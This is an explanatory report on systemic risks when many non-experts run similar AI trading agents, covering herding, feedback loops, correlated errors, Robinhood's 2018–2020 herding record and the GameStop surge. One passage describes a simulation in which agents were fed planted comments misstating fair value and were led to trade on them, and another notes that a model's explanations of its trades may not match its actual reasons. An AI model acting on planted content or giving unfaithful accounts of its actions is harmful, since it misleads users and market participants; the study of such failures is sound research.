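# Risks from many non-experts running similar AI agents

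## What can go wrong when many people run similar AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as placing orders or sending messages, without a person directing each step. A language model is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. By itself it answers questions, but it works as an agent once someone connects it to a brokerage account, a mailbox or a folder of files and leaves it running. The language model an agent uses is called its underlying model, and millions of other people often use the same one.

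Starting an agent used to take some technical skill. In May 2026 Robinhood, an American stock-trading app, opened its platform to agents that customers built or connected themselves, and Robinhood (2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers have since opened an account for one. In September the company announced a version built into the app. According to *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the customer names the agent, opens a dedicated account for it and picks one of three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. No step requires code. Customers approve each order by default but can let the agent trade alone, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026).

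Many of these customers will be non-experts who can start an agent but have no training in its task or in supervising it. For example, someone who has never traded options can approve an options order without being able to properly check it.

### Why the agents end up alike

Many people can end up running similar agents without coordinating, partly because few companies make the models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites figures that give one provider 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and three providers 88% of what businesses spend on models. Chatbot use is only a rough guide to which models agents run on, but there is little reason to expect agents to be spread across more providers.

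Non-expert users also have no particular reason to change an agent's default settings, such as a loss limit or trading schedule, so most of a product's customers end up with the values that one team chose. Similarly, agents that read the same price service and news site receive the same mistakes within the same minute. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warning that AI could promote herding because many actors get "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator".

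Agents can also share add-ons and instructions. Robinhood's announcement included packages of data and tools from outside suppliers that customers can attach to their agents, and one popular package would supply thousands of agents. Someone who does not know how to direct a trading agent will quite likely copy a prompt word for word from a video or a forum post.

### Three risks

Herding means many actors making the same choice at about the same time. Suppose 50,000 people ask their shopping agents to buy the best kettle under $40. The agents run on the same model, read the same few review pages and order the same kettle. That kettle sells out by noon, while an equally good one is still in stock.

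In a feedback loop, the result of an action, such as a price rise, prompts more of the same action. Airlines tend to raise a fare as the seats sell. If many travellers tell their agents to book as soon as the fare starts to climb, each booking pushes the fare up and sets off the next. Traders call this pattern positive-feedback or momentum trading, which means buying what has recently risen and selling what has recently fallen. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) note in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that it can exaggerate price movements. The loop can also drive prices down. Kohli recounts that in October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold into a falling market to limit losses, and the sales deepened the fall. Language models may be prone to this kind of trading. In research that Kohli cites, their forecasts of returns extrapolated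 from recent returns roughly three times as strongly as human forecasts did.

The third risk is diffuse accountability, where harm comes from many small acts and several firms, so no single party is clearly responsible. For example, if 300 agents each reserve tables at four restaurants for Saturday night to keep their owners' options open, then cancel three of the four that afternoon, the restaurants throw food away. But each owner made one ordinary request, the firm that sold the agent supplied a general tool, and the company that trained the model knew nothing about the restaurants.

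*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it to a purpose, a user puts it to work, and a recipient is affected by the result without having helped produce it. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and users may not know those weaknesses. Some faults arise only when two firms' components interact, so neither firm could have found them by testing its own. The paper is mostly about regulated businesses such as banks, which employ people to manage risk, unlike a private person with an agent on a phone. In the restaurant case, tracing the whole chain behind one agent would not settle much, because cancelling one table is hardly a wrong.

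### Copying and coinciding

Actors can herd because they copy one another, or because they respond alike to a common source. Economists have studied the copying more closely.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 diners who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, that none of them knows. General opinion gives A a 51% chance of being better. Each diner also has a private hint, as reliable as anyone else's. Ninety-nine hints point to B, but the diner whose hint points to A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers the first one's hint, which cancels her own, so she follows general opinion and also goes to A. She would have gone to A whatever her hint, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 therefore go to A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that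 B is better.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this process an informational cascade, which occurs when a person does best to follow those who went before, regardless of her own information. In the paper's simplest model, where each person either adopts something or rejects it, a cascade begins as soon as adopters outnumber rejecters by two, or the reverse. Cascades often settle on the wrong answer. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that if each person's private hint is right 55% of the time, this happens with probability 0.434, only slightly less than the 0.45 probability that one person relying on a single hint would be wrong. Because cascades rest on so little information, a modest piece of public news can reverse them.

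The basic model fits choosing a restaurant better than buying shares. In the model, the price stays fixed while people choose, but early buyers of a share push its price up, which makes it less attractive to later buyers.

Agents that share a model can all buy the same thing in the same second without observing or contacting one another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call the human version "spurious" herding and consider it efficient, because investors are responding sensibly to real news. For example, when interest rates rise, shares become less attractive, and many investors separately decide to sell some. Agents may also be responding to real news, but they may instead share a quirk in how their model reads the news, and it would not be efficient for 100,000 agents to act on that quirk.

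Some evidence suggests that copying is the smaller risk with AI agents. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people do, though changes to the set-up could induce them to herd. Hiding other people's trades can stop a cascade of copying, but it has no effect on agents that never looked at those trades. Trading records alone also can't show whether traders copied each other, because a common reaction to a public announcement produces the same clusters of trades as imitation (New York Fed, 2015).

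### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that N agents each place an order, and each gets the size somewhat wrong, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of one agent's error, roughly the error's typical size, and σ² is the variance. The correlation of errors, ρ (rho), is the degree to which different agents are wrong in the same direction at the same time. It runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to trading agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, because independent mistakes cancel. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor because it doesn't depend on N, so adding agents never reduces it.

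The floor comes from the large number of pairs of agents. The variance of the total error is the sum of N individual variances, each σ², plus ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. With 100,000 agents there are about ten billion pairs, so even a small correlation adds far more variance than the individual terms do. Dividing the total variance by N² gives the formula for the variance of the average.

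If 100,000 agents make uncorrelated order errors (ρ = 0), each with a standard deviation of 10 shares, the variance of their average error is 100/100,000, or 0.001, and its standard deviation is about 0.0316 shares. Multiplying by 100,000 gives a standard deviation of about 3,160 shares for the total error. If ρ = 0.05 instead, the variance of the average is 0.00095 + 5, its standard deviation is about 2.24 shares, and the standard deviation of the total is about 224,000 shares, some 70 times larger. Each agent is equally accurate in both cases, so even a thorough test of one agent would give the same result.

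The same calculation gives the number of fully independent agents whose average would be equally reliable, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Standard deviation of total error, in shares | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,160 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 224,000 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 707,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.05 is a mild assumption, given that *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents on the same model. The formula also assumes that the average error is zero, so it leaves out any bias that all the agents share. If every agent orders two shares too many, that bias adds 200,000 shares in one direction.

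### When similarity does harm

Similar agents are useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They began with traders who bought and sold at random, then gradually replaced them with agents that all used the same language model. The larger the agents' share, the closer the price stayed to the true value, and this held for all three models tested. Each agent responded to the same gap between price and true value by trading to close it, so the price reached the true value faster.

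Something similar can be true of people who take advice from AI but still make their own trades. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied customers of an American wealth platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini. Adopting the assistant raised their investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points, and cut the expected return they lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points. It is mostly good for many people to get the same advice about diversification if the advice is sound.

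Similarity causes harm mainly when agents share an error. Ross and colleagues ran their market again and showed every agent, in every round, eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders, whose mistakes cancel out. The test was harsh because the comments were unanimous and told the agents to trade on the lower value, so it shows how the failure works but not how often to expect it.

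A shared error is harder to absorb when agents act quickly. Kohli simulated agents that check every client's portfolio daily and trade at once, and compared them with a conventional automated adviser that holds identical views but reviews each client every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents' worst sell-offs moved the market 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as the adviser's. In the same simulations, reliance on one model crowded clients into the same individual shares but did not worsen market-wide sell-offs, which came from automatic risk rules that triggered together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses mathematical models with illustrative numbers and concludes instead that the shared model is itself the source of risk, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any one model. Neither account has yet been tested against data from a real market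 full of agents. If Kohli is right, the agents' default settings deserve at least as much attention as the choice of model.

How much an error matters also depends on liquidity, which is how easily an asset can be traded without moving its price. An excess of 224,000 shares is less than half a percent of a day's trading in a company with a daily volume of 50 million shares. In a small company with a daily volume of 300,000, the same excess is three quarters of a day's trading, and the price will jump.

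Finally, the error has to continue for a while with no one watching. An agent that trades at night is designed to run unsupervised. Requiring the user's approval helps less than one might hope, because Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve a machine's suggestions all day tend to start approving them without checking.

### Why retail trading is the closest comparison

Retail trading, in which people invest their own money, is the best-documented precedent. Brokers and exchanges record the time and price of each order, so researchers can see who moved together and what it cost. Shopping and e-mail leave no public record of that quality. Many retail traders are non-experts, and they use a few popular apps that show everyone much the same screen. Because every purchase is also someone's sale, the whole market can't be buying as a herd, so researchers have to look for herds within distinct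 groups, such as the customers of one app or the followers of one adviser.

People are an imperfect stand-in for agents, though. They take longer to notice a message, think about it and act, which spreads a crowd's orders over hours or days. They also differ more in their savings, tolerance for risk and willingness to ignore advice. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises coordination games in which Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer tested this. When the rules rewarded players for choosing differently from one another, the human players' choices became more varied, while the language models' choices stayed as alike as before.

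Investigators can also ask a trader afterwards why she bought, and check her account against her messages. A language model will also produce a plausible explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues caution that it has no necessary connection with the truth. If the firms involved have kept the model and its inputs, investigators can run it again on the same inputs, which they can't do with a person. The human record is therefore a weak guide to how a crowd of agents would form, but a better guide to what happens to prices once the orders arrive, because an exchange fills a buy order in the same way whether a person or a program sent it.

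## How the Robinhood app concentrated its users' buying, 2018 to 2020

Until August 2020 Robinhood published how many of its customers held each stock, which let researchers track the choices of a large group of mostly inexperienced investors hour by hour. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used these counts to study whether the app itself led people to buy the same stocks. The figures for individual tests come from the paper's July 2021 draft, which describes the tests in detail. The draft and the published abstract both report the main result, that the stocks Robinhood users rushed into each day trailed the market by an average of 4.7% over the next 20 trading days. The draft said that the app's features could partly explain the behaviour, and the published abstract says that they do.

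Robinhood was the first broker to offer commission-free trading on a simple phone app. By May 2020 it had 13 million users, half of them first-time investors. Their average age was 31, compared with 50 for all American retail investors, according to Oklahoma State University's *All in*. In early 2020, Robinhood users traded 40 times as many shares per dollar in their accounts as customers of Charles Schwab, an older broker.

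### Counting a herd

A website called Robintrack collected Robinhood's counts of how many users held each stock, about once an hour from May 2018 to August 2020. On the afternoon of 3 August 2020, 645,535 users held Apple. The counts cover people, not shares or dollars, and they miss much of the trading, because a stock's count stays the same if 500 people buy into it while 500 others sell all their shares.

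Barber and colleagues found that the ten stocks that gained the most Robinhood holders each day accounted, on average, for 34.6% of the total increase in holders across all stocks whose count rose. A similar calculation for retail investors at all brokers, based on the public record of trades, gave 23.6%. That group includes Robinhood's customers, so the gap between them and other retail investors is probably wider. Selling was less concentrated in both groups, at 25.4% for Robinhood users and 14.1% for retail investors generally.

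Attention-induced trading would produce this difference between buying and selling. An investor can't compare thousands of stocks, so she buys from the few she has noticed. When she sells, she only has to look through the stocks she already owns, and the average Robinhood user owned about three. Anything that draws many investors' attention to a stock at once therefore sets off a rush of buying without a matching rush of selling.

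To find these rushes, Barber and colleagues looked each day at stocks that had at least 100 holders the day before and had gained more since. They ranked these stocks by percentage increase in holders and called the top 0.5% herding episodes. This gave 4,884 episodes, about nine a day. In the median episode, a stock gained around 290 holders, and its count rose by 56%. Because the definition is relative, it identifies episodes even on days with little buying, and the smallest episode involved just 16 new holders.

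On an ordinary day, a given stock had roughly a 0.12% chance of an episode. That chance was about ten percentage points higher if the stock had had an episode the day before, and about five points higher if its price change, up or down, had been among the previous day's 20 largest. This pattern is consistent with a feedback loop, but a news story that runs for two days would produce much the same pattern.

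### The Top Mover list

The strongest evidence about the app comes from its "Top Movers" list of 20 stocks. Most financial websites show the day's biggest gainers and biggest losers separately, and people search for the gainers about twice as often as the losers. Robinhood put both in one list, ranked by the size of the price change since the previous close, so a stock that had fallen 30% appeared above one that had risen 25%.

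Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood users bought losers about as eagerly as gainers, while other retail investors preferred gainers. Among retail investors generally, a loser drew at least 133 fewer net purchases than a gainer of the same rank, a difference about as large as dropping ten places in the ranking. This is the pattern we would expect if the list was steering Robinhood users, but perhaps Robinhood attracted more bargain hunters, who like to buy after a fall whatever the app shows them.

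Robinhood's list left out companies worth less than $300 million, which made it possible to test this. A company worth $310 million that has just dropped 12% should appeal to a bargain hunter about as much as one worth $290 million that has done the same. Barber and colleagues compared big movers just above the $300 million line with stocks just below it that had moved by similar amounts. Within $50 million of the line, the stocks above it gained between 96 and 247 more holders during the day than those below, depending on how the researchers adjusted for company size. They repeated the comparison with three wider bands. Across all four bands, all twelve estimates were positive, and nine were significant at the 5% level.

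The same test at a pretend line of $250 million, where nothing in the app changes, showed no significant jump in holders. But the estimates ranged from 58 more holders to 111 fewer and were too imprecise to rule out much.

The test is good evidence that the screen itself influenced what people bought. Barber and colleagues didn't have the actual list, which changed through the day, so they reconstructed it from overnight price moves. Errors in the reconstruction would more likely hide an effect than create one. The larger limitation is that the result applies to companies worth around $300 million and doesn't show how much of the overall herding came from the list.

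Much of this concentration may have come from sources other than the app. Barber and colleagues identified an equal number of herding episodes in the trades of retail investors at all brokers, and 73% of them involved the same stocks on the same days as the Robinhood episodes. Part of this overlap arises because the all-broker data include Robinhood users' trades. But news and forums such as Reddit's WallStreetBets reach customers of every broker, and would have led many of them to the same stocks even without the app.

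### When the app went down

During three outages in 2020, Robinhood's customers couldn't trade for a few hours while everyone else could, so any drop in retail trading shows roughly how much of it was theirs. Barber and colleagues measured the drop for all stocks, for the 50 most popular on Robinhood, and for the 50 "high-attention" stocks that seemed most likely to have a herding episode, based on recent price moves, trading volume, web searches and news.

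| Outage in 2020 | All stocks | 50 most popular on Robinhood | 50 high-attention stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March, nearly all day | 0.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 March, late morning | 1.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| 18 June, around midday | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The figures show how many percentage points retail investors' share of all trades fell. On 2 March, that share fell 6% below its usual level across all stocks, 28% below for the high-attention stocks and 36% below for the popular ones. Heavy trading probably didn't cause the outages, since volume on the two March days was moderate for the period and volume on 18 June was the lowest of the 21 days around it.

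The March outages fit the claim that Robinhood users were unusually drawn to attention-grabbing stocks. The June outage barely fits it, because trading in high-attention stocks fell only slightly more than trading in general. This evidence calls for some caution because there were only three outages, two of them on consecutive days at the start of the pandemic.

An outage also can't separate the app's effect from that of its users, because it takes both out of the market at once. Robinhood's customers might have bought the same stocks through any other broker. The $300 million cutoff is more informative, since the same customers were using the same app on both sides of it. Outages are still useful for measuring how a group of traders affects a market, and researchers have since used ChatGPT outages in a similar way.

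### What happened to prices

On the day of a herding episode, the stock rose 14% on average, although about a third of the stocks fell sharply. Barber and colleagues found that the average stock then trailed the market by 3.5% after five trading days and by 4.7% after 20, and that nearly two-thirds of the stocks did worse than the market.

Stocks lost more after larger rushes of Robinhood buyers. Barber and colleagues found more than 20,000 episodes in which the number of users holding a stock rose by at least 10% in a day, with an average loss of 1.8% over the next 20 days. When the number rose by at least 50% and the stock gained 1,000 or more new holders, the average loss was 8.5%. With the threshold at 750%, the loss reached 19.6%, but only 45 increases in over two years were that large.

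Some users bought early and sold near the top, but Barber and colleagues estimate that Robinhood users as a group lost 4.3%, and that they did 5.5% worse than if they had put the same money into a fund tracking the S&P 500. The estimates compare average purchase and sale prices around each episode. Other traders seem to have expected the falls. Short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less, rose on herding days by more than eight times its normal daily level, even after allowing for news and the day's price change.

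Showing that the herding caused the losses is harder, because stocks that jump in price often fall back no matter who bought them. When Barber and colleagues adjusted for recent returns, the five-day loss shrank only from 2.9% to 2.6%. Stocks that had dropped overnight before users rushed in also lost 1.5–2.3% over five days, which an ordinary fall after a jump can't explain. Neither check rules out a third factor, such as an enthusiastic forum post that reached buyers everywhere.

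Over five days, stocks of companies worth less than $1 billion lost about 4% relative to the market, while those of larger companies showed no detectable loss. Shares priced above $5 lost less than 1%, so very cheap shares must account for much of the average loss. Small companies' shares are less liquid, so this pattern fits the idea that the buying itself moved prices.

### Why the average user did well anyway

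Welch (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, used the same counts and reached a much more favorable conclusion. Welch combined all users' holdings into one portfolio and found that it had good timing and good alpha from mid-2018 to mid-2020. Alpha is the return beyond what an investor would expect for taking the same kinds of risk. Robinhood users added to their holdings when the market crashed in March 2020 and gained when it recovered.

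Barber and colleagues ran a similar calculation and found an alpha indistinguishable from zero, a weaker result than Welch's but not underperformance.

Both findings can be true because the herding episodes were a small part of what users owned. Welch found that users leaned mainly towards heavily traded stocks, most of them in big companies. The draft's averages allow a rough estimate. About nine episodes a day, each with some 1,100 new holders, add about 10,000 new positions a day, or 200,000 over 20 trading days. Users held about 15 million positions on an average day, so the recent episodes made up 1.3% of them. If each of those positions lost 4.7% over the 20 days, the whole portfolio would lose about 0.06%, or 0.003% a day, which is around a tenth of the margin of error on Barber and colleagues' daily alpha.

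A broker that watched only its customers' average returns would have seen nothing wrong. The average would combine customers who bought and held Apple, who probably did fine, with those who bought the day's most popular small stock every week, who probably did badly. It would also leave out any harm to people who weren't Robinhood customers.

### The effect on everyone else

Eaton, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Retail trader sophistication and stock market quality*, looked for that wider harm by comparing outages at Robinhood with outages at traditional retail brokers, focusing on stocks popular with retail investors. When Robinhood went down, order imbalances (buying minus selling, as a share of trading) shrank, the stocks became more liquid and their prices swung less. All three measures moved the other way when a traditional broker went down.

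The proposed explanation involves market makers, the firms that stand ready to both buy and sell a stock. A market maker earns a little on each trade as long as buyers and sellers roughly balance. If nearly everyone wants to buy, it has to keep selling and ends up with a large position that loses money if the price keeps rising. To protect itself, it charges more or trades less, which makes the stock harder for anyone to trade.

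Herding can occur even when many retail trades are sales. In Barber and colleagues' herding episodes, the average stock had about 3,500 retail purchases and 2,700 retail sales on the day.

The comparison between brokers suggests that retail trading isn't harmful in itself. Barber and colleagues cite research by Ozik, Sadka and Shen in which the surge of retail trading during the pandemic generally made stocks cheaper to trade. Eaton and colleagues conclude that herding by inexperienced investors can make popular stocks less liquid, while other retail trading makes the market work better. But the two groups also differ in age and experience, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from Robinhood's design.

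A companion study, *Retail Option Traders and the Implied Volatility Surface* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2022), found a similar effect in options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. During outages at retail brokers, option prices generally implied smaller future swings in share prices, and the drop was larger for the kinds of option that retail investors tend to buy. Prices of long-dated options, which retail investors more often sell, implied larger swings. In both cases, prices moved as they would if retail investors' usual buying or selling had stopped.

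### A simple screen as a common signal

Millions of Robinhood customers opened the same app and saw the same 20 stocks, so they could end up buying the same ones without talking to one another. In the terms used earlier for herding, this was more a common response to a shared source than copying. Customers could also copy one another, because the app had a "Most Popular" list and anyone could look up how many users held each stock.

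Nothing on the Top Mover list was false or hidden, so a rule requiring accurate information would have changed nothing. The effect came from a designer's choice of which 20 stocks to show everyone, and in what order. Barber and colleagues suggest that the app's simplicity strengthened the effect. Robinhood offered five charting indicators, while TD Ameritrade, a traditional broker, offered 489, and people with less to look at are more likely to look at the same thing. That seems plausible, but their tests cover the list, not the number of indicators.

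### What an AI agent would change

All of this evidence is about people making their own trades before AI agents were available to them. Still, an agent would affect some parts of the mechanism differently from others.

Limited attention is the easiest cause of concentrated buying to remove. An agent can go through all 7,200 or so securities in the Robintrack data, so it doesn't need a list of 20, but it may get one anyway. If an agent's data package has a function that returns the day's biggest movers, and the agent calls it first, its choice is as narrow as a Robinhood user's was. The owner may also have seen the list and told the agent to buy something from it.

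Agents that search more widely could still concentrate their buying. People who read the same list scattered their purchases across it, but if 100,000 agents score every stock by the same method and buy the highest-scoring one, they all buy the same stock. That would do little harm if they choose a giant company or an index fund. If they choose a $200 million company whose shares cost $3, the Robinhood record suggests that the buyers would lose money.

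AI agents may well share Robinhood users' tendency to chase returns. Kohli cites research in which language models' forecasts relied more heavily on recent returns than people's did. Agents that simply chased returns would crowd into big gainers, whereas Robinhood users spread their money over both big gainers and big losers. However, an agent's instructions or training data could include the finding that stocks tend to fall back after a rush of retail buying.

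Robinhood's rules partly explain the imbalance between buying and selling. The app didn't let users sell short, so a user who thought a stock was overpriced had fewer ways to act on that view than one who liked it. The sceptic could sell shares she already owned or, where available, buy a put option, which gives the right to sell at a set price and gains value when the share price falls. An AI agent trading under the same restriction would have the same limited choices, however good its judgement.

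Agents could also act much faster than people. If they all check the same data at 9:30 every morning, they could send the same orders within a minute, which would give market makers far less time to find sellers.

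## The GameStop surge of January 2021

In January 2021, retail investors drove up the share price of GameStop, an American chain of video-game shops, while discussing their plans openly on Reddit. The number of accounts trading GameStop in a day rose from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month to almost 900,000 on 27 January, according to an October 2021 report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Fox Business summarised in *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*. By comparison, a typical herding episode on Robinhood brought a stock a few hundred new holders.

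### From $17 to $483 and back

Many professional investors had sold GameStop's shares short because they thought the company was dying, as people no longer needed a shop to buy games. Short interest is the number of shares that traders have borrowed and sold but not yet bought back. It stayed around 100% of GameStop's shares throughout 2020, according to SEC findings reported by Fortune (2021). It can exceed 100% because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again.

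Reddit users had discussed GameStop since 2019, including the chance of a short squeeze, according to the news summary *Fun facts from the US SEC report on January’s GameStop saga*. Much of the discussion was on WallStreetBets, a forum for discussing risky trades. In mid-January 2021, Ryan Cohen of the online pet shop Chewy joined GameStop's board, and the share price rose sharply.

GameStop shares closed at $17.25 on 4 January, according to Hu, Jones and colleagues' *The Rise of Reddit*. On 27 January they rose nearly 135% to close at $347.51, The Logic reported, and the next day they peaked at $483. By 2 February the price was more than 80% below that peak, according to Linklaters' *U.S. federal court dismisses claims that Robinhood wrongly restricted “meme stock” trades*. Between 13 and 29 January investors traded an average of 100 million GameStop shares a day, 14 times as many as a year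 earlier, according to Above the Law's *SEC’s New Report on GameStop Stock Surge Is Pretty Wild* (2021). Shares in several other companies popular on social media, known as "meme stocks", surged at the same time, including those of the cinema chain AMC.

### How a rise can feed itself

Investors, regulators and academics have proposed three feedback loops to explain the surge. In the simplest, a sharp rise puts a stock in the news, more people notice it and buy, and the price rises again.

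In a short squeeze, investors who bet against a stock end up buying it. Suppose a hedge fund borrows a share and sells it for $20. If the price then rises to $80, the fund is down $60, and its losses could grow without limit. Its broker demands more cash as security until the fund gives up and buys the share at whatever price it can get. That purchase pushes the price up further, which adds to other short sellers' losses. Melvin Capital, a hedge fund with a large short position in GameStop, lost so much that it received $2 billion from Citadel and about $750 million from Point72, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC GameStop report backs Gensler push to toughen rules*.

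A gamma squeeze works through options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price. The seller is usually a dealer, who loses money if the share price rises. Dealers protect themselves by holding some of the shares. How many they need depends on the option's delta, the amount its value changes when the share price moves by $1.

Suppose a dealer has sold calls on 1,000 shares at a set price of $60, and the share trades at $40. The calls may well expire worthless, so their delta is about 0.2 and the dealer holds 200 shares as a hedge. If the share rises to $55, delta might reach 0.5, and the dealer has to buy another 300. Gamma is the rate at which delta changes as the share price moves. When many dealers buy at once, their buying raises the price, which raises delta, and they have to buy again.

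### Which loops the evidence supports

The SEC staff thought enthusiasm among buyers was the main cause of the surge. They found that short sellers bought back shares, which helped raise the price. But these purchases were a small fraction of all buying, and the price stayed high after their direct effect should have faded.

The staff found no evidence of a gamma squeeze. Individual customers' trading in GameStop options grew from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January, but most of the growth was in purchases of puts, which pay off when a share falls. Dealers were also buying calls, not selling them. A dealer who owns calls sells shares as the price rises, which slows the rise.

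The finding on short sellers is weaker than it seems. GameStop had roughly 70 million shares, and short sellers had to buy back about that many. Investors traded about 100 million shares a day, or 1.2 billion over the 12 trading days from 13 to 29 January. Even if short sellers had bought back every share they owed, their purchases would have been less than 6% of the total. Forced buyers can also move the price more than willing ones, because they can't wait for a better offer.

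The staff's data also had gaps. In *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (2022), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Joshua Mitts and five colleagues point out that the staff worked out each account's position from trades made after 24 December 2020. A fund that had sold short earlier that month would have appeared to have no position. In *Squeezing Shorts Through Social Media Platforms*, Allen, Haas and colleagues (2023) used records of share lending instead. The average loan of GameStop shares had been open for about 85 days before the surge but less than 40 during it, which suggests that many long-standing short sellers closed their positions. Allen and colleagues conclude that short squeezes took place in GameStop and in six of the 12 other stocks they studied.

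The dispute over options is harder to settle. Mitts and colleagues argue that the boom in puts could also have fed the rise. A dealer who sells a put protects itself by selling shares short, and buys some of them back as the price climbs. Baig, Strong and Zaynutdinova (2025), in *Seeking Gamma*, reply that these purchases only undo the dealer's earlier sales. They think a gamma squeeze occurred but began in autumn 2020, when GameStop rose from $6.68 to $16.56 and dealers were already buying shares as protection. If they are right, the SEC staff looked for the squeeze in the wrong months.

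A gamma squeeze would probably explain only a small part of GameStop's rise. Across 15 gamma squeezes that Baig and colleagues identified in meme stocks, the average gain beyond normal returns was 19.5% on the first day and 16.6% over the next 22 trading days. GameStop rose about 28-fold in under three weeks.

The SEC staff didn't say how much of the rise came from each loop, and Mitts and colleagues say they can't measure either squeeze without the regulator's confidential data. The loops are also hard to separate in principle, because some people bought GameStop expecting a squeeze, and the staff counted their buying as "positive sentiment". This buying may have raised the price more than the squeeze itself did.

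### A crowd with a plan

Heavy short selling wasn't enough to cause a surge. Allen and colleagues looked at companies in similar industries with similar short interest but little or no discussion on social media. During the squeeze, retail trading became more closely tied to price movements in the meme stocks but not in these companies' stocks. The researchers also found no sign that automated accounts had added to the rise in posts.

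*Game on* (Pedersen, 2022) models how an idea spreads through a forum. Naive investors learn from the people they follow, "fanatics" never change their minds, and rational investors trade on the evidence over short or long horizons.

People who never change their views can determine what a group comes to believe. Suppose naive investors start out believing a share is worth $20. Each week they form a new estimate, giving 80% weight to their own group's average, 15% to a fanatic who always says $200, and 5% to an analyst who always says $20. Their estimate is $47 after one week and about $69 after two, and it eventually settles at $155. That final figure is an average of the two fixed views, with the fanatic's counting three times as much as the analyst's, and it doesn't depend on what the investors first believed. Fanatical and rational views also come to dominate in Pedersen's model, where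 the balance depends on which of them influential people follow.

Hu and colleagues tested the model on Reddit data and found broad support for it. When posts were more positive in networks with influential members, retail investors bought more and short sellers bet less against the stocks.

The GameStop surge differed from the Robinhood herding of earlier years, in which people mostly bought the same stock because they had seen the same screen. When people crowd into a stock by accident, each purchase raises the price for the next buyer, so someone whose AI agent happens to pick a popular stock would rather that nobody else had picked it. Pedersen explained in a talk for Markus' Academy, *GameStop and Predatory Trading*, that predatory traders profit from the price rise they cause because they force or trick others into buying. A WallStreetBets user hoping for a squeeze therefore had a reason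 to recruit other buyers and urge them not to sell.

Planning in public also gives other people some warning. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 85% of hedge funds said they were tracking retail message boards. Agents that make similar choices because they share a model don't have to post anything, although a fund could run the same model to guess what they will buy.

GameStop's buyers were less united than they appeared on the forum. They included hedge funds and other institutions as well as retail traders. Hasso, Mueller and colleagues (2021) found that, among retail traders, those who usually traded volatile stocks were more likely to sell before the peak.

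### Why brokers stopped the buying

In 2021, a trade in US shares took two business days to complete. During that time, a clearing house called the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) guaranteed that the buyer would get the shares and the seller the money, even if one of their brokers failed. Every morning, each broker had to leave a deposit, called margin, which the NSCC would use to complete the broker's trades if that broker failed (Bodson, *Written Testimony of Michael C. Bodson*, 2021).

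The size of the deposit depends largely on how much the broker's unfinished trades could lose. If half of a broker's customers buy a stock and half sell it, their orders mostly cancel out and add little risk. Robinhood's customers were mainly buying, and they were buying the same few volatile stocks, so Robinhood had to deposit more. If they had bought at $350 and Robinhood had then failed, the NSCC would have had to pay $350 for shares that might soon be worth $100.

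House Financial Services Committee staff reconstructed what followed in a June 2022 report. At 5:11 a.m. on 28 January, the NSCC's system notified Robinhood that it needed about $3.7 billion on deposit by 10 a.m. Robinhood had about $700 million there. About $1.4 billion of the total was ordinary margin, more of it for AMC than for GameStop. The other $2.2 billion was an "excess capital premium charge", which applies when a broker's ordinary margin exceeds its spare capital. The formula was public, but Robinhood had left the charge out of its planning and didn't have the money.

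Early that morning, Robinhood's executives decided to stop customers from buying 13 stocks, including GameStop, while still letting them sell. At 9:11 a.m., 19 minutes before the market opened, the NSCC cancelled the $2.2 billion charge. It also cancelled the charges for the five other brokers that faced them, waiving $9.7 billion in all. Robinhood then paid the $734 million it still owed.

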